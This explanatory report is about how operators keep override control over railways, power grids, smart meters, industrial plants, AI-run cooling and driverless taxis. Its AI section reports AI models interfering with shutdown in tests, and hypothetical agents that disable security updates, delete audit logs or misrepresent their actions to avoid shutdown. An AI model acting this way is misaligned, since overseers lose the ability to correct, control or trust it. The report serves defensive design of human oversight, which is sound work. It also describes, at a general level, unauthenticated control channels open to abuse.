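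A railway can limit what an impostor can do, without making it harder to stop a train, by letting anyone stop trains but requiring an authenticated instruction from the control room before they restart. This doesn't prevent false stops, and it makes each one longer, but it keeps an impostor from cancelling a genuine stop. It also gives somebody a clear duty to check the line. For a railway that can't afford a new radio for years, this seems a reasonable compromise.

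### Why replacement takes so long

Signed commands, like those that some traffic signals and electricity meters accept, would fix the American brake link. The technology is old and cheap, but the railways have to install it in a very large number of devices owned by many companies.

Ondas (2025), which helped develop the radio standard for the new link, estimates that more than 25,000 locomotives and about 45,000 end-of-train devices need upgrading. The company hopes to sell some of the replacements, so it has an incentive to estimate high, but upgrading even half as many would be a big job.

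The AAR chose the new radio standard in April 2025, and Ondas then expected upgrades to begin in 2026. By March 2026 the schedule had slipped, and Ondas (2026) now expects the complete specifications by the end of 2026 and the first products in 2027, 22 years after the first report to the AAR. Ondas promotes the new link mainly for running longer trains and exchanging data more reliably, with better security as one of several benefits. As with Poland's faster trains, other improvements are helping to justify the cost of authentication.

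No manufacturer can fix the old link alone. If one company's end-of-train device required signed commands, it would ignore brake commands from every locomotive that couldn't sign them. Siemens, which makes devices for both ends, therefore plans no software fix and refers customers to CISA's advisory. The advisory's general advice, such as using firewalls and keeping equipment off the internet, is sound for control rooms but can't protect a radio link between the two ends of a train.

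American railways also exchange locomotives and wagons with each other, so a new device will often travel with an old one. If the companies have upgraded half of the locomotives and half of the end-of-train devices, and crews pair them at random, only a quarter of trains will have new equipment at both ends. A quarter will have old equipment at both ends, and half will have one of each.

| Share of devices upgraded | Both ends new | Mixed | Both ends old |
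|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |

Trains that mix old and new devices need a link that works with both, or the driver loses the separate channel to the rear brakes. But a new device that still accepts the old command is no better protected than the one it replaced. The Dutch traffic lights had the same problem. Railways won't be able to switch off the old command until they have paid for most of the upgrade.

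This also gives each company less reason to upgrade first. A railway that upgrades early pays the full cost, but its trains stay exposed whenever they run with another company's old equipment. Poland has a milder version of the problem, because a locomotive that travels beyond the GSM-R lines still needs the old radio, and train companies must pay to install both.

Railways can avoid some random pairing, which is the worst way to manage the change, because many trains shuttle between the same mine and port or never leave one company's tracks. If a company equips both ends of those trains first and sets the new devices to refuse old commands, those trains will be protected years before the rest of the fleet.

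## Remote disconnection of electricity meters and rooftop solar

A command to disconnect electricity meters could reach every home in a country if all the meters are on one network, whereas a false radio-stop signal in Poland halts only the trains that receive it, a few dozen at worst.

### The off switch in the meter

In 2010, Britain was planning to replace its 47 million meters with smart meters that suppliers could turn off remotely. A utility could already cut off a large customer, such as a factory or a data centre, at the substation, but cutting off a home usually meant sending someone to the door. Suppliers wanted the switch so that they could move customers who didn't pay their bills to prepayment without getting a court order against each one, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a blog post announcing a paper of the same name by the Cambridge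 computer scientists Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria. The Register (2010) adds that utilities expected the meters to help them control supply when demand was high.

Anderson and Fuloria warned that the switch would create a "strategic vulnerability". With a switch in every home, an enemy could cut off a country's electricity by sending commands that the meters accept, instead of attacking power stations or substations, which are limited in number and often guarded. Sending a million commands takes hardly more effort than sending one.

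The court order that suppliers wanted to avoid was a safeguard. It made mass disconnection impossible because someone outside the company had to agree to each disconnection.

The surest protection is to leave the switch out, and the post's author was not convinced that the government should accept the suppliers' case for including it. Suppose the switch saves suppliers £50 million a year, and an attack that used it would cost the country £10 billion (both figures are invented). The switch is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack is below 1 in 200 a year. But suppliers keep the savings while everybody shares the cost of a blackout, so they may want the switch even when the country would be better off without it.

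### Why many small devices can be worse than one large one

A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second, so its operator keeps some power in reserve in case a large power station fails. Suppose the reserve is 1,000 MW. Losing one rooftop solar system that produces 4 kW makes almost no difference. Even if 500,000 such systems each break down independently on one day in 1,000, only about 500 are down at any time, and the grid loses 2 MW.

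If one command switches off all 500,000 rooftop solar systems at the same moment, the grid loses 2,000 MW, twice its reserve. Protective equipment then has to cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Disconnecting meters causes the opposite problem. If a million homes, each using 1 kW, are disconnected at once, power stations are producing 1,000 MW too much, and some may shut down automatically to prevent damage.

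Rooftop solar has already reached this scale in Australia. PV Tech's *Australia's NEM sets minimum demand record as rooftop solar reaches 15GW* (2025) reports that at noon on 4 October 2025, rooftop solar supplied an estimated 15,091 MW, or 61% of demand, on the country's main grid. That left a record low of 9,666 MW for all other sources to supply. If a false command had switched off a tenth of the rooftop systems, those sources would have had to raise their output by about 16% almost at once.

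### How Britain guards the switch

Britain kept the remote disconnection switch in its smart meters and tried to prevent anyone from using it on a mass scale. ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* reports that the government invited GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, to help design the system's security. The system was to have several layers of protection against somebody disconnecting all the meters at once.

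As one layer of security, independent laboratories test each type of meter against security requirements, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, certifies those that pass. According to the Smart Energy Code Company, suppliers can communicate only with certified equipment.

Suppliers reach the meters through a network that a separate company, DCC, built and runs with guidance from the NCSC. Signatures alone can't prevent a mass disconnection. A meter that requires signed commands will ignore an outsider, but an intruder who has taken over a supplier's computers may be able to sign commands just as the supplier does. Because commands pass through DCC's separate network, Britain has a second place to check them.

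A simple check is to count the commands. If a supplier normally disconnects 200 homes a day, the network company could hold any commands after the 500th that day until the supplier confirms by a separate channel that they are genuine. An intruder would then cut off 500 homes instead of 5 million. The party that requests disconnections shouldn't control the check. If the supplier could raise the limit from the same computers it uses to send commands, an intruder could raise it too. The consultancy Talan (2025) points to ten clauses in the Smart Energy Code, the industry's rulebook, on anomaly detection, which means looking for unusual patterns such as a surge in commands.

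Such a limit has little downside, because suppliers have almost no legitimate reason to disconnect a million homes through their meters on the same day.

The limit on commands doesn't help if meters can disconnect without one. Hunn, a critic quoted by ITPro, warned that a rogue programmer at a metering company could add code that made every meter turn itself off on a chosen date a year later. Laboratory testing is the main defence against this, and it is probably weaker than the limit on commands, because a few lines of code that do nothing for a year are easy to miss. Buying meters from several manufacturers would at least keep one programmer from reaching all of them.

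### Australia's emergency backstop

Australia can't rely on a limit like this for rooftop solar, because it sometimes needs to send a genuine command to a very large number of homes.

On a mild, sunny day, rooftop solar can meet so much of the demand that little is left for the large generators that help keep the grid stable. If demand on those generators falls below a secure minimum, somebody has to reduce the solar output. *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025), by AEMO, which operates Australia's main grids, defines the emergency backstop as the means of doing this when other options have run out.

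The market operator holds this override but doesn't control the solar systems directly. According to Endeavour Energy's *What is the solar emergency backstop?*, the operator may instruct distributors, the companies that own the local wires, to reduce some rooftop solar remotely for a short time. In Western Australia, the electricity retailer Synergy sends the commands. New South Wales is phasing in its own version from late 2026 for new and upgraded systems of up to 200 kW, according to the NSW Government's *Emergency Backstop Mechanism*.

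The command to rooftop solar systems does less harm to a household than disconnecting its meter. In South Australia, newer systems stop sending power to the grid but keep supplying the house, which can still draw power from the grid. If this backstop fails, the last resort is to disconnect whole neighbourhoods that are sending solar power into the grid, which leaves everyone there without electricity.

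In most states, the command travels over the internet from the distributor to a server run by the solar equipment's manufacturer or another technology company, and from there to the home. Each must be able to recognise the others. Distributors told AEMO in 2025 that they needed a nationally consistent way to manage digital certificates, and Australia has since launched a platform for this. Energy Networks Australia's *Australia delivers world first national energy cybersecurity platform* reports that it has issued certificates to four distributors and five companies on the manufacturers' side, including Fronius and Sungrow. The competition regulator, the ACCC, allowed the distributors to set up the platform together on condition that it provide only this kind of secure communication.

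Certificates don't stop an intruder who has taken over a manufacturer's server, because the server's certificate is genuine and the systems connected to it already accept its commands. A large manufacturer may therefore have nearly as much power over the grid as a distributor, even though it doesn't hold the override.

### What happened when Australia used it

AEMO describes three emergencies in South Australia, along with tests there and in Western Australia.

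| Date | Occasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2021 | Emergency, South Australia | 71 MW curtailed, of which 40 MW by raising the voltage |
| November 2022 | Emergency, South Australia | 30–40% of the older remotely managed systems responded |
| 15 February 2024 | Emergency, South Australia | 4.9 MW curtailed out of 11.1 MW from homes eligible for the newer scheme |
| 22 August 2024 | Test, South Australia | About 49% of the older systems responded |
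| 13 March 2025 | Test, Western Australia | Systems with a capacity of 208 MW responded, 67% of the total |

The older systems in South Australia depend on "relevant agents", companies that households appoint to turn down their solar when the distributor, SA Power Networks, tells them to. In 2021, these agents contributed only 14 MW of the reduction. Direct control of larger solar sites contributed 17 MW. SA Power Networks got the remaining 40 MW by slightly raising the voltage on its wires, which makes solar systems cut their output. In November 2022, higher voltage provided at least two-thirds of the reduction.

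Raising the voltage is a crude method, and frequent use can harm customers' equipment. But it doesn't need an internet connection, a manufacturer's server or correctly configured software in the home, so it works as a separate channel. An impostor would have to get into the distributor's own controls to use it. South Australia relied on this method for several years while it learned to manage the solar systems individually.

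The February 2024 event was small, but AEMO's analysis of it shows why an override can reach so few of its targets. Homes eligible for the newer scheme were generating 11.1 MW. The households were using 2.2 MW of this themselves, which the scheme deliberately leaves alone. Another 2.0 MW came from systems that had not passed a connection test, and 0.8 MW came from systems that had passed but didn't respond on the day. A further 1.0 MW came from households that had chosen a low fixed limit on what they send to the grid, instead of remote control, and were exceeding it.

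Poor installation is a large part of the problem. In the early stages of a scheme, only 30–50% of systems are typically set up correctly, and it usually takes two or three years to reach 70–80%. Between 70% and 85% of correctly installed systems respond to a command, so after those two or three years about 50–68% of all the systems that should respond would do so. In Queensland, which sends the signal over the power lines, inspectors at first found that only 26% of the installed devices they assessed met the requirements. The figure rose to 59% after the distributors told installers to fix the faults.

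This uncertainty makes the override hard to use accurately. If the market operator needs to remove 300 MW and expects half the systems to respond, it must send the command to systems producing 600 MW. But if 68% respond, the command removes 408 MW. Regular tests narrow the range, and Synergy tests its whole fleet twice a year. When a test reveals a serious fault with one manufacturer's systems, Synergy stops counting on them until the fault is fixed.

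Some commands also arrive late. AEMO wants systems to respond within about an hour, but in past events systems from four manufacturers took one to three hours, and a few took up to six. With a six-hour delay, a solar system responds to a midday command when the sun is already low. No rule requires manufacturers to keep their servers reliable enough for emergencies. One Victorian distributor drafted an agreement to require this but found no legal way to impose it.

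Penalties for poor work have helped more households keep to the fixed limits. SA Power Networks requires installers to set up a minimum share of systems correctly, and raises that minimum over time. After it added the fixed limits to this scheme, compliance rose from 40% of households in February 2024 to 97% in June 2025.

Solar systems also need to return to normal after an override. In the August 2024 test, the distributor curtailed about 28,000 systems, and 26 of them took more than a month to recover. Six had apparently still not recovered by May 2025. These were a tiny share of the total, but each of those households was losing income because of a test, and nobody had a clear duty to send a technician.

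### What a device does when the connection is lost

The newer South Australian systems contact the distributor's server every hour. Normally a home may send up to 10 kW per phase to the grid (most homes have a single phase). If the connection fails for long enough, the system falls back to a 1.5 kW limit that the installer set in advance. In February 2024, this fallback delivered 0.8 MW of the 4.9 MW reduction from systems that the distributor couldn't reach.

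The older systems have no such fallback mode. Their agents send one command to stop generating and another to restart. A system that is offline when the stop command is sent keeps generating, and one that is offline for the restart command may stay off.

A cautious fallback can itself disrupt the grid if many homes lose contact at the same time. Suppose 100,000 homes are each sending 5 kW to the grid when the distributor's server fails. When they all drop to 1.5 kW, the grid loses 350 MW, although nobody has issued an override. AEMO therefore advises designers to consider the failure of a whole server as well as the loss of one home's internet connection.

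Spreading the response over time would reduce both this danger and the harm from a false command. If each solar system waited for a random period of up to an hour before acting, a command to remove 600 MW would take effect at about 10 MW a minute. After ten minutes, a false command would have removed only 100 MW, and the control room could cancel it. The delay would have to be built into the solar systems as an interlock, because an intruder could switch off a delay set on a server. It would also slow the response to real emergencies, which may be acceptable on a sunny afternoon that forecasters had predicted, but not a few minutes after a major power line has failed. Distributors could still raise the voltage in sudden emergencies.

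### A radio command that anyone could imitate

Parts of Europe control small generators with a much older system. 38C3's *BlinkenCity* (2024), the abstract of a talk at a German hacker conference, describes a network run by the company EFR that sends radio commands from three towers to more than 1.3 million receivers, which switch street lamps and control part of Europe's renewable generation. Positive Security's *BlinkenCity* (2025), the researchers' own account, reports that the commands are neither encrypted nor authenticated, and argues that the renewable generation they control could be enough to cause a Europe-wide blackout.

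The researchers say EFR threatened them with lawsuits and publicly denies the risk. The two sides may partly be arguing about different things. Others can check the radio signal for the missing authentication. It is much harder to establish whether somebody could black out Europe, because that depends on how many generators would respond, how quickly, and how much reserve the grid had at the time, and nobody can test it on the real grid. EFR could be right that a blackout is unlikely even though the receivers accept false commands, as trains with the old Polish radio do.

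The lasting fix is to replace the receivers with equipment that checks who sent a command. If each replacement cost €150 including a technician's visit, a figure made up for illustration, replacing 1.3 million receivers would cost about €195 million. Until all are replaced, grid operators can reduce the danger by switching the largest generators to the new equipment first. If a tenth of the receivers control half of the generation, replacing that tenth would halve the power an impostor could switch.

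### The attack on Polish wind and solar farms

About a year after the talk, on 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to such incidents, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction. The attackers damaged control equipment at the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The distributors lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

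The attackers thus made an override unavailable instead of using it. The farms kept generating without instructions, which was fortunate on a cold, snowy day when Poland needed electricity. The same behaviour would have made matters worse on a sunny Australian afternoon with too much solar power, so the South Australian systems cut back when they lose contact. The right fallback for a generator therefore depends on whether the grid is more likely to have too little power or too much.

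The attackers also had enough access to disrupt generation. CERT Polska concludes that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. This is somewhat reassuring about attacks that must break into sites one by one, although these attackers had automated part of the work. Little can be inferred from it about a system in which a single command reaches a million devices.

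On the same day, the attackers tried to destroy data at a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, but its security software blocked them. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) disclosed an attack on a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 people. That attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment equipment, but staff restored operation before anyone lost heating.

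These attacks exploited ordinary weaknesses. At the farms, much of the equipment still had its factory passwords, and remote logins didn't require a second proof of identity. At the smaller plant, a private mobile network let any device on it communicate with any other, a setting that is common in Poland. The attackers also erased the farms' remote-access devices, so investigators couldn't recover complete logs from any of them. An audit log has to be copied somewhere else as it is written, or an attacker can destroy it along with the equipment.

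The damage was probably limited because Polish distributors generally require the farms to communicate with them over a narrow type of link, which makes it harder for someone who has taken over a wind farm to reach the distributor's own network.

### Signatures that can be replaced

Signed commands protect a meter or solar system only as long as nobody can forge the signatures. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any meter or solar system uses one of them. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.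 Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the most sensitive US government systems to speed up the same move. It also told them to build in the ability to change algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) adds a warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

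The advice also matters for household meters, though it wasn't written for them. An AI company can update its servers within months, but a meter or solar system may stay in place for 15 years or more. If its chip can't run a new signature method, somebody has to visit the home and replace it. A distributor that has 500,000 of these devices and can make 1,000 visits a day would need 500 working days, or about two years. Buyers should therefore ask for enough spare memory and processing power to run a different method, even if nobody yet knows which one.

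The ability to update a device is also a risk, because someone who can install false software on a meter doesn't need to forge a disconnection command. The device should accept an update only if it has a valid signature. But if attackers learn to forge signatures before the manufacturer replaces the signature method, the device will accept their false updates too. The manufacturer has to replace the method while it is still secure, or give the device a second, unrelated method at the factory and require both signatures on every update.

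The check also has to be switched on. Some controllers at the Polish farms could verify signatures on new software, but CERT Polska found that nobody had enabled the check on any of them.

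## Taking control back from an AI that runs a plant

When staff take a cooling system or a chemical works out of an AI's control, the pumps keep turning, so something else has to control them immediately, and the override works only as well as whatever takes over. A rooftop solar system, by contrast, doesn't need anyone to run it once a distributor has switched it off.

### Google's AI-run cooling

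Servers in Google's data centres overheat if the cooling fails. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to the staff. The staff found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether they could have the energy savings without the work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed, in which the AI changes the settings itself.

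Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The AI discards any action it has little confidence in, then picks from the rest the actions that use the least energy while staying within safety limits set by the data-centre staff. It sends its choice to the data centre, where a local control system checks it against a second set of limits before carrying it out.

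The second check runs on a different computer, inside the building. A fault or an intruder in the cloud can't remove it, as long as nobody can change the local limits from the cloud.

Staff can leave AI control at any time. The local system then falls back to running the cooling by fixed rules, like those industry used before AI. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically moves to a neutral state. It makes these transfers smoothly to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

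At launch, the AI improved the energy efficiency of the cooling by 12% over its historical level, and by about 30% nine months later. These figures come from the developers. They cover only the cooling, so the percentage saving on a data centre's whole electricity bill was smaller. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the staff or the automatic checks took control from the AI, which would be better evidence about the override than the energy savings.

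Using this override costs little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cooling draws 10 MW under the fixed rules and 7 MW under the AI. An hour without the AI then wastes 3 MWh, or $240 at $80 per MWh. Requiring a second person's approval over such a small sum would make no sense, and an impostor who forced the data centre out of AI control would achieve little beyond a higher bill. Anyone on shift can safely hold such an override. Switching the AI back on deserves more care, because the problem that made the staff switch it off may still be there.

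The fallback gets harder to use as the AI gets better. Google's AI learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which surprised the staff. When the fixed rules take over, the plant may be in a state those rules would never have produced. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range at first, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Each widening takes the plant further from the conditions that the rules produce and the staff know.

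### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Control engineers call the general pattern the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which nobody can fully check, runs the plant as long as it does so safely. The backup is a simpler controller that engineers can test thoroughly, and a monitor switches control between the two. The backup has to keep the plant safe but doesn't have to run it efficiently.

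The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still rescue the plant, which is well before anything breaks. For a cooling system, the latest safe moment is when the temperature reaches

takeover temperature = damage limit − rate of rise × (time to notice + time to recover)

Suppose a server hall normally runs at 24°C and the servers suffer damage above 32°C. The worst settings the AI could choose would heat the hall by 0.5°C a minute, and the fallback needs four minutes to bring in enough extra cooling.

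| What detects the problem | Time to notice | Latest takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check every 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 29.9°C |
| Automatic check every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 27.5°C |
| A member of staff | 15 minutes | 22.5°C |

The last figure is below the hall's normal temperature, so a person who needs 15 minutes would have to take over before anything had gone wrong. The automatic monitor therefore has to protect this hall against fast failures, because a human override can't, however firmly the rules guarantee it. The human override is for slower problems, such as an AI that saves energy by wearing out the pumps.

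As the table also shows, a fast monitor is worth paying for even if nothing ever fails, because it lets the AI operate at temperatures up to almost 30°C, while the slower one has to intervene at 27.5°C.

Plants where a failure could kill people add another layer, the safety instrumented system. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* describes it as hardware and software that do nothing from day to day but are always ready. When they detect dangerous conditions, they return the plant to safe levels or shut it down. Like the conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet, the safety system works whatever the cause of the danger. It doesn't have to keep the plant producing, so it can be far simpler than either controller.

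### The attack on the safety system

In 2017 attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malware, known as Triton, on its safety controllers, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The malware gave them complete remote control of the system that was supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency. If they had disabled it, a dangerous fault could have continued unchecked. Fortune (2022) reports that the plant's work involved sulfur, which can cause an explosion if it isn't properly regulated.

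Bugs in the attackers' software led to their discovery. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The investigation that followed uncovered the malware. The attackers later got into a file server at the plant again to find out how the plant had responded. US prosecutors have charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian government research institute, over the attack.

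The safety controllers correctly stopped the plant when they detected a fault in themselves. But without the bugs, perhaps nobody would have noticed the attack until the plant needed its safety system. A single failed attack is weak evidence of how likely such attacks are, but it does show that a capable attacker will put a lot of work into defeating the layer everything else depends on.

The controllers had a physical key switch, with one position that lets engineers change the controller's program and another for normal operation. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the key was in the program position during the attack. The normal position would probably have kept the attackers out, because neither a person nor an AI can turn a key over a network. But a key left in the program position gives no protection, and leaving it there is convenient for the next engineer who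 has to make a change.

The FBI advises plants to audit their keys regularly, to have a procedure for changing a key's position, and to show an alarm on the control-room displays whenever a key is in the program position. The alarm is probably the most useful, because the next shift can see that somebody left the key in that position. Schneider Electric, which makes the controllers, released a corrected version in June 2018, but the FBI warned in March 2022 that older versions were still in use.

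Triton's developers had to build it for one particular type of controller, but most attackers don't need anything so specialised. Greig's *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (2026) describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Much of the affected equipment was on the internet when it should never have been, or had a default password or no password. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that attackers now use AI agents to automate parts of their intrusions, including at critical infrastructure organisations. The agents use familiar methods but work faster and against more targets, which makes an attack on a neglected plant more likely.

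### What newer AI changes in a plant

Since 2018, AI has moved into plant equipment. December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC sorts its uses by how close they are to the machinery. Language models and AI agents are used mostly in the office, on data exported from the plant. In the control room, predictive models warn of equipment that is about to fail. Closest to the machinery, some modern local controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep the plant in a known safe state.

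That last use weakens the Simplex pattern. The local controller is supposed to be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. If it also relies on a trained model, its behaviour is harder to predict, and the plant needs something even simpler to fall back on.

An operator may not know that it has bought an AI, because manufacturers are building AI into their devices. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise buyers to insist on contracts that disclose the AI features and let the operator disable them under agreed conditions. They also suggest asking whether the equipment can run without the manufacturer's cloud. Without such contract terms, only the manufacturer may be able to turn the AI off.

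Several pieces of the agencies' advice bear directly on the override:

- Operators should decide in advance how badly an AI has to perform before the plant returns to conventional automation.
- Where an AI is updating the control logic itself, there should be points at which a person has to step in, triggered for example by a safety threshold or by a separate sensor.
- Data should flow out of the plant to the AI, preferably over one-way links, without giving the AI a permanent way back in.

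The advice on data flow would rule out Google's design. A cloud-based AI that receives data but can't send anything back can only make recommendations, which someone at the plant has to carry out. Google's staff wanted to be rid of that work. An operator who wants a cloud AI in direct control has to open a return path, and then the local check on each command keeps an intruder in the cloud from running the plant. Putting the AI inside the plant avoids the return path but puts it on the same network as the equipment.

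The agencies' guidance is voluntary, though some laws require operators to keep a human override. The agencies note that international technical standards for AI mostly cover office computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial plants. An engineer trying to prove an AI controller safe therefore has little to test it against, which is a good reason to base the proof of safety on the simpler layers instead.

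### Keeping the override out of the AI's reach

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Precautions against this are also useful against ordinary faults and against an intruder who has taken over the AI, so an operator has reason to take them without knowing why the models interfered or whether the one in its own plant would.

Google's cooling AI needed few such precautions because it only proposed cooling settings. A modern agent may be able to read files, run commands and change other software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude running a plant. For operators who use agents to run a plant anyway, the safeguards it recommends are still the best available.

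The first safeguard is that the AI has no credentials for the override, so it can neither use nor block it. The directorate advises that agents should be unable to change their own permissions, and that people should decide which actions need human approval. In a plant, the AI also shouldn't be able to change the local limits, the monitor or the fallback software. Operators will be tempted to let it, because AI is good at maintaining software. The directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to save energy might likewise find that raising a temperature limit saves the most.

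An agent effectively has any credential it can find, which is how PocketOS lost its database. In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, advice mainly for developers on incidents in which advanced AI agents do things that nobody told them to do. It tells organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. One of its examples is an agent operating physical equipment without authorisation.

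The second safeguard is that the AI cannot write to its audit log. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case in which an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, which destroys the evidence. The directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. In a plant, the local controller is well suited to keeping the log because it receives every command from the AI and can record what the equipment does next. The AI's explanation can go in a separate file for investigators to compare with the log.

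Staff also need information from sources other than the AI. The directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, and recommends several independent monitors that compare an agent's reports with the system's logs. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

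Suppose the AI's display shows 24°C in the server hall and a thermometer on the wall shows 29°C. The staff can take control before working out which is right, because running the hall without the AI costs only a few hundred dollars an hour. Staff at a chemical works, where an unnecessary shutdown may cost far more, would want a third reading first. The readings also have to be independent. The directorate suggests having redundant agents check each other's work, but two copies of one model that read the same faulty sensor will probably agree.

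Both sets of 2026 guidance recommend a quick way to stop an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants agents to stop by default and refer uncertain situations to a person. Stopping by default is sensible for office tasks that can wait, but a plant keeps running, and an agent that stops halfway through a change may leave one valve open and another closed. The fallback controller must therefore be able to take over from any point in the agent's work, and engineers should test it by stopping the agent at awkward moments. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise confirming that the agent is properly contained before it resumes.

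### Staff who rarely take over

Even with all these arrangements, a person can have a working override and no idea how to run the plant after using it. The less often an AI fails, the less practice the staff get. If a plant has five shift teams and the AI has to give up control twice a year, each team takes over about once every two and a half years, and some of its members will have left between one time and the next.

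There is little direct evidence for the loss of manual skills that CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, relays a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The respondents were estimating, and many of the other 85% could presumably sustain some manual operations for that long. The obstacle may also be a lack of staff rather than a lack of skill. The figure doesn't separate plants that use AI from those that don't, so it can't show that AI is to blame. But it does suggest that most operators could run fully on manual control for only a day or two.

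Some evidence points the other way. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant recovered from the attack in time, and drills helped Facebook's engineers in 2021.

Returning to conventional automation takes much less skill than returning to manual control. When Google's staff leave AI control, fixed rules run the chillers, so the staff don't have to work them by hand. An operator who keeps its old automation in working order therefore depends less on what its staff remember. Operators may be tempted to let the old system decay once the AI outperforms it. Dan Fuenffinger, who worked with the AI at one of Google's data centres, told Gamble and Gao, "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does." Rules can also become outdated. If a site replaces its chillers and nobody rewrites the rules, the fallback will run the new chillers with rules written for the old ones.

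Regular practice would help with both problems, and in a data centre it is cheap. In the earlier example, running the cooling without the AI for one eight-hour shift a month would waste 24 MWh, or about $1,900, and give up roughly 1% of the AI's yearly savings. Each of the five teams would get a turn every five months, and staff would find outdated rules on a quiet day. Planned shifts don't teach anyone to diagnose a strange fault at night, so staff also need drills in which something unexpected goes wrong.

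Too many alarms can make an override unusable as well. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI distract staff and can lead them to make more mistakes. An AI that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. If a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 of them, the staff get about 105 false alarms a year. If it also flags two real faults, fewer than one alarm in 50 is genuine, and the staff will learn to ignore the alarms.

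In the data centre, the monitor can switch to the fallback every time and notify the staff afterwards. At an hour each, the 105 false alarms would waste about $25,000 of electricity a year, which is cheap protection for the servers. A chemical works can't shut down twice a week for false alarms. It could shut down only when two independent monitors both raise an alarm, which would cut false alarms to about one every ten years. But if each monitor misses 5% of real faults, the pair will miss nearly 10%, the same trade-off as in a two-person rule. The staff would have to catch the remaining faults, with even less practice than before.

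## Emergency officials and driverless cars

The staff who take control of a plant back from its AI usually work for the company that runs the plant. A fire chief who wants 20 driverless taxis out of a street doesn't work for the taxi company, and the cars have no drivers to instruct. California has responded by giving emergency officials legal power over the fleets. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* dates the law, AB 1777, to 27 September 2024, but the emergency powers took effect only on 1 July 2026. A power cut in San Francisco between those dates showed why officials wanted the powers.

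### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a hearing at which Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, spoke of fire engines and buses stuck behind the taxis.

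Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car sometimes first asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. In one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they asked for so many confirmations at once that a backlog built up and cars stood waiting. Some also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

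During the same surge, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports one wait of 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo acknowledged that the requests from its cars had delayed its answers to hotline calls.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had a faster way to reach Waymo. Lightsource reports that he phoned a Waymo chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed immediately. A little after 7 p.m. that Saturday, Waymo announced that it was suspending service, according to Mission Local (2025), and told its cars to pull over so that it could bring them back to depots in waves. The mayor's call may have prompted the suspension, but a city can't rely on an override that depends on the mayor reaching a chief executive by phone.

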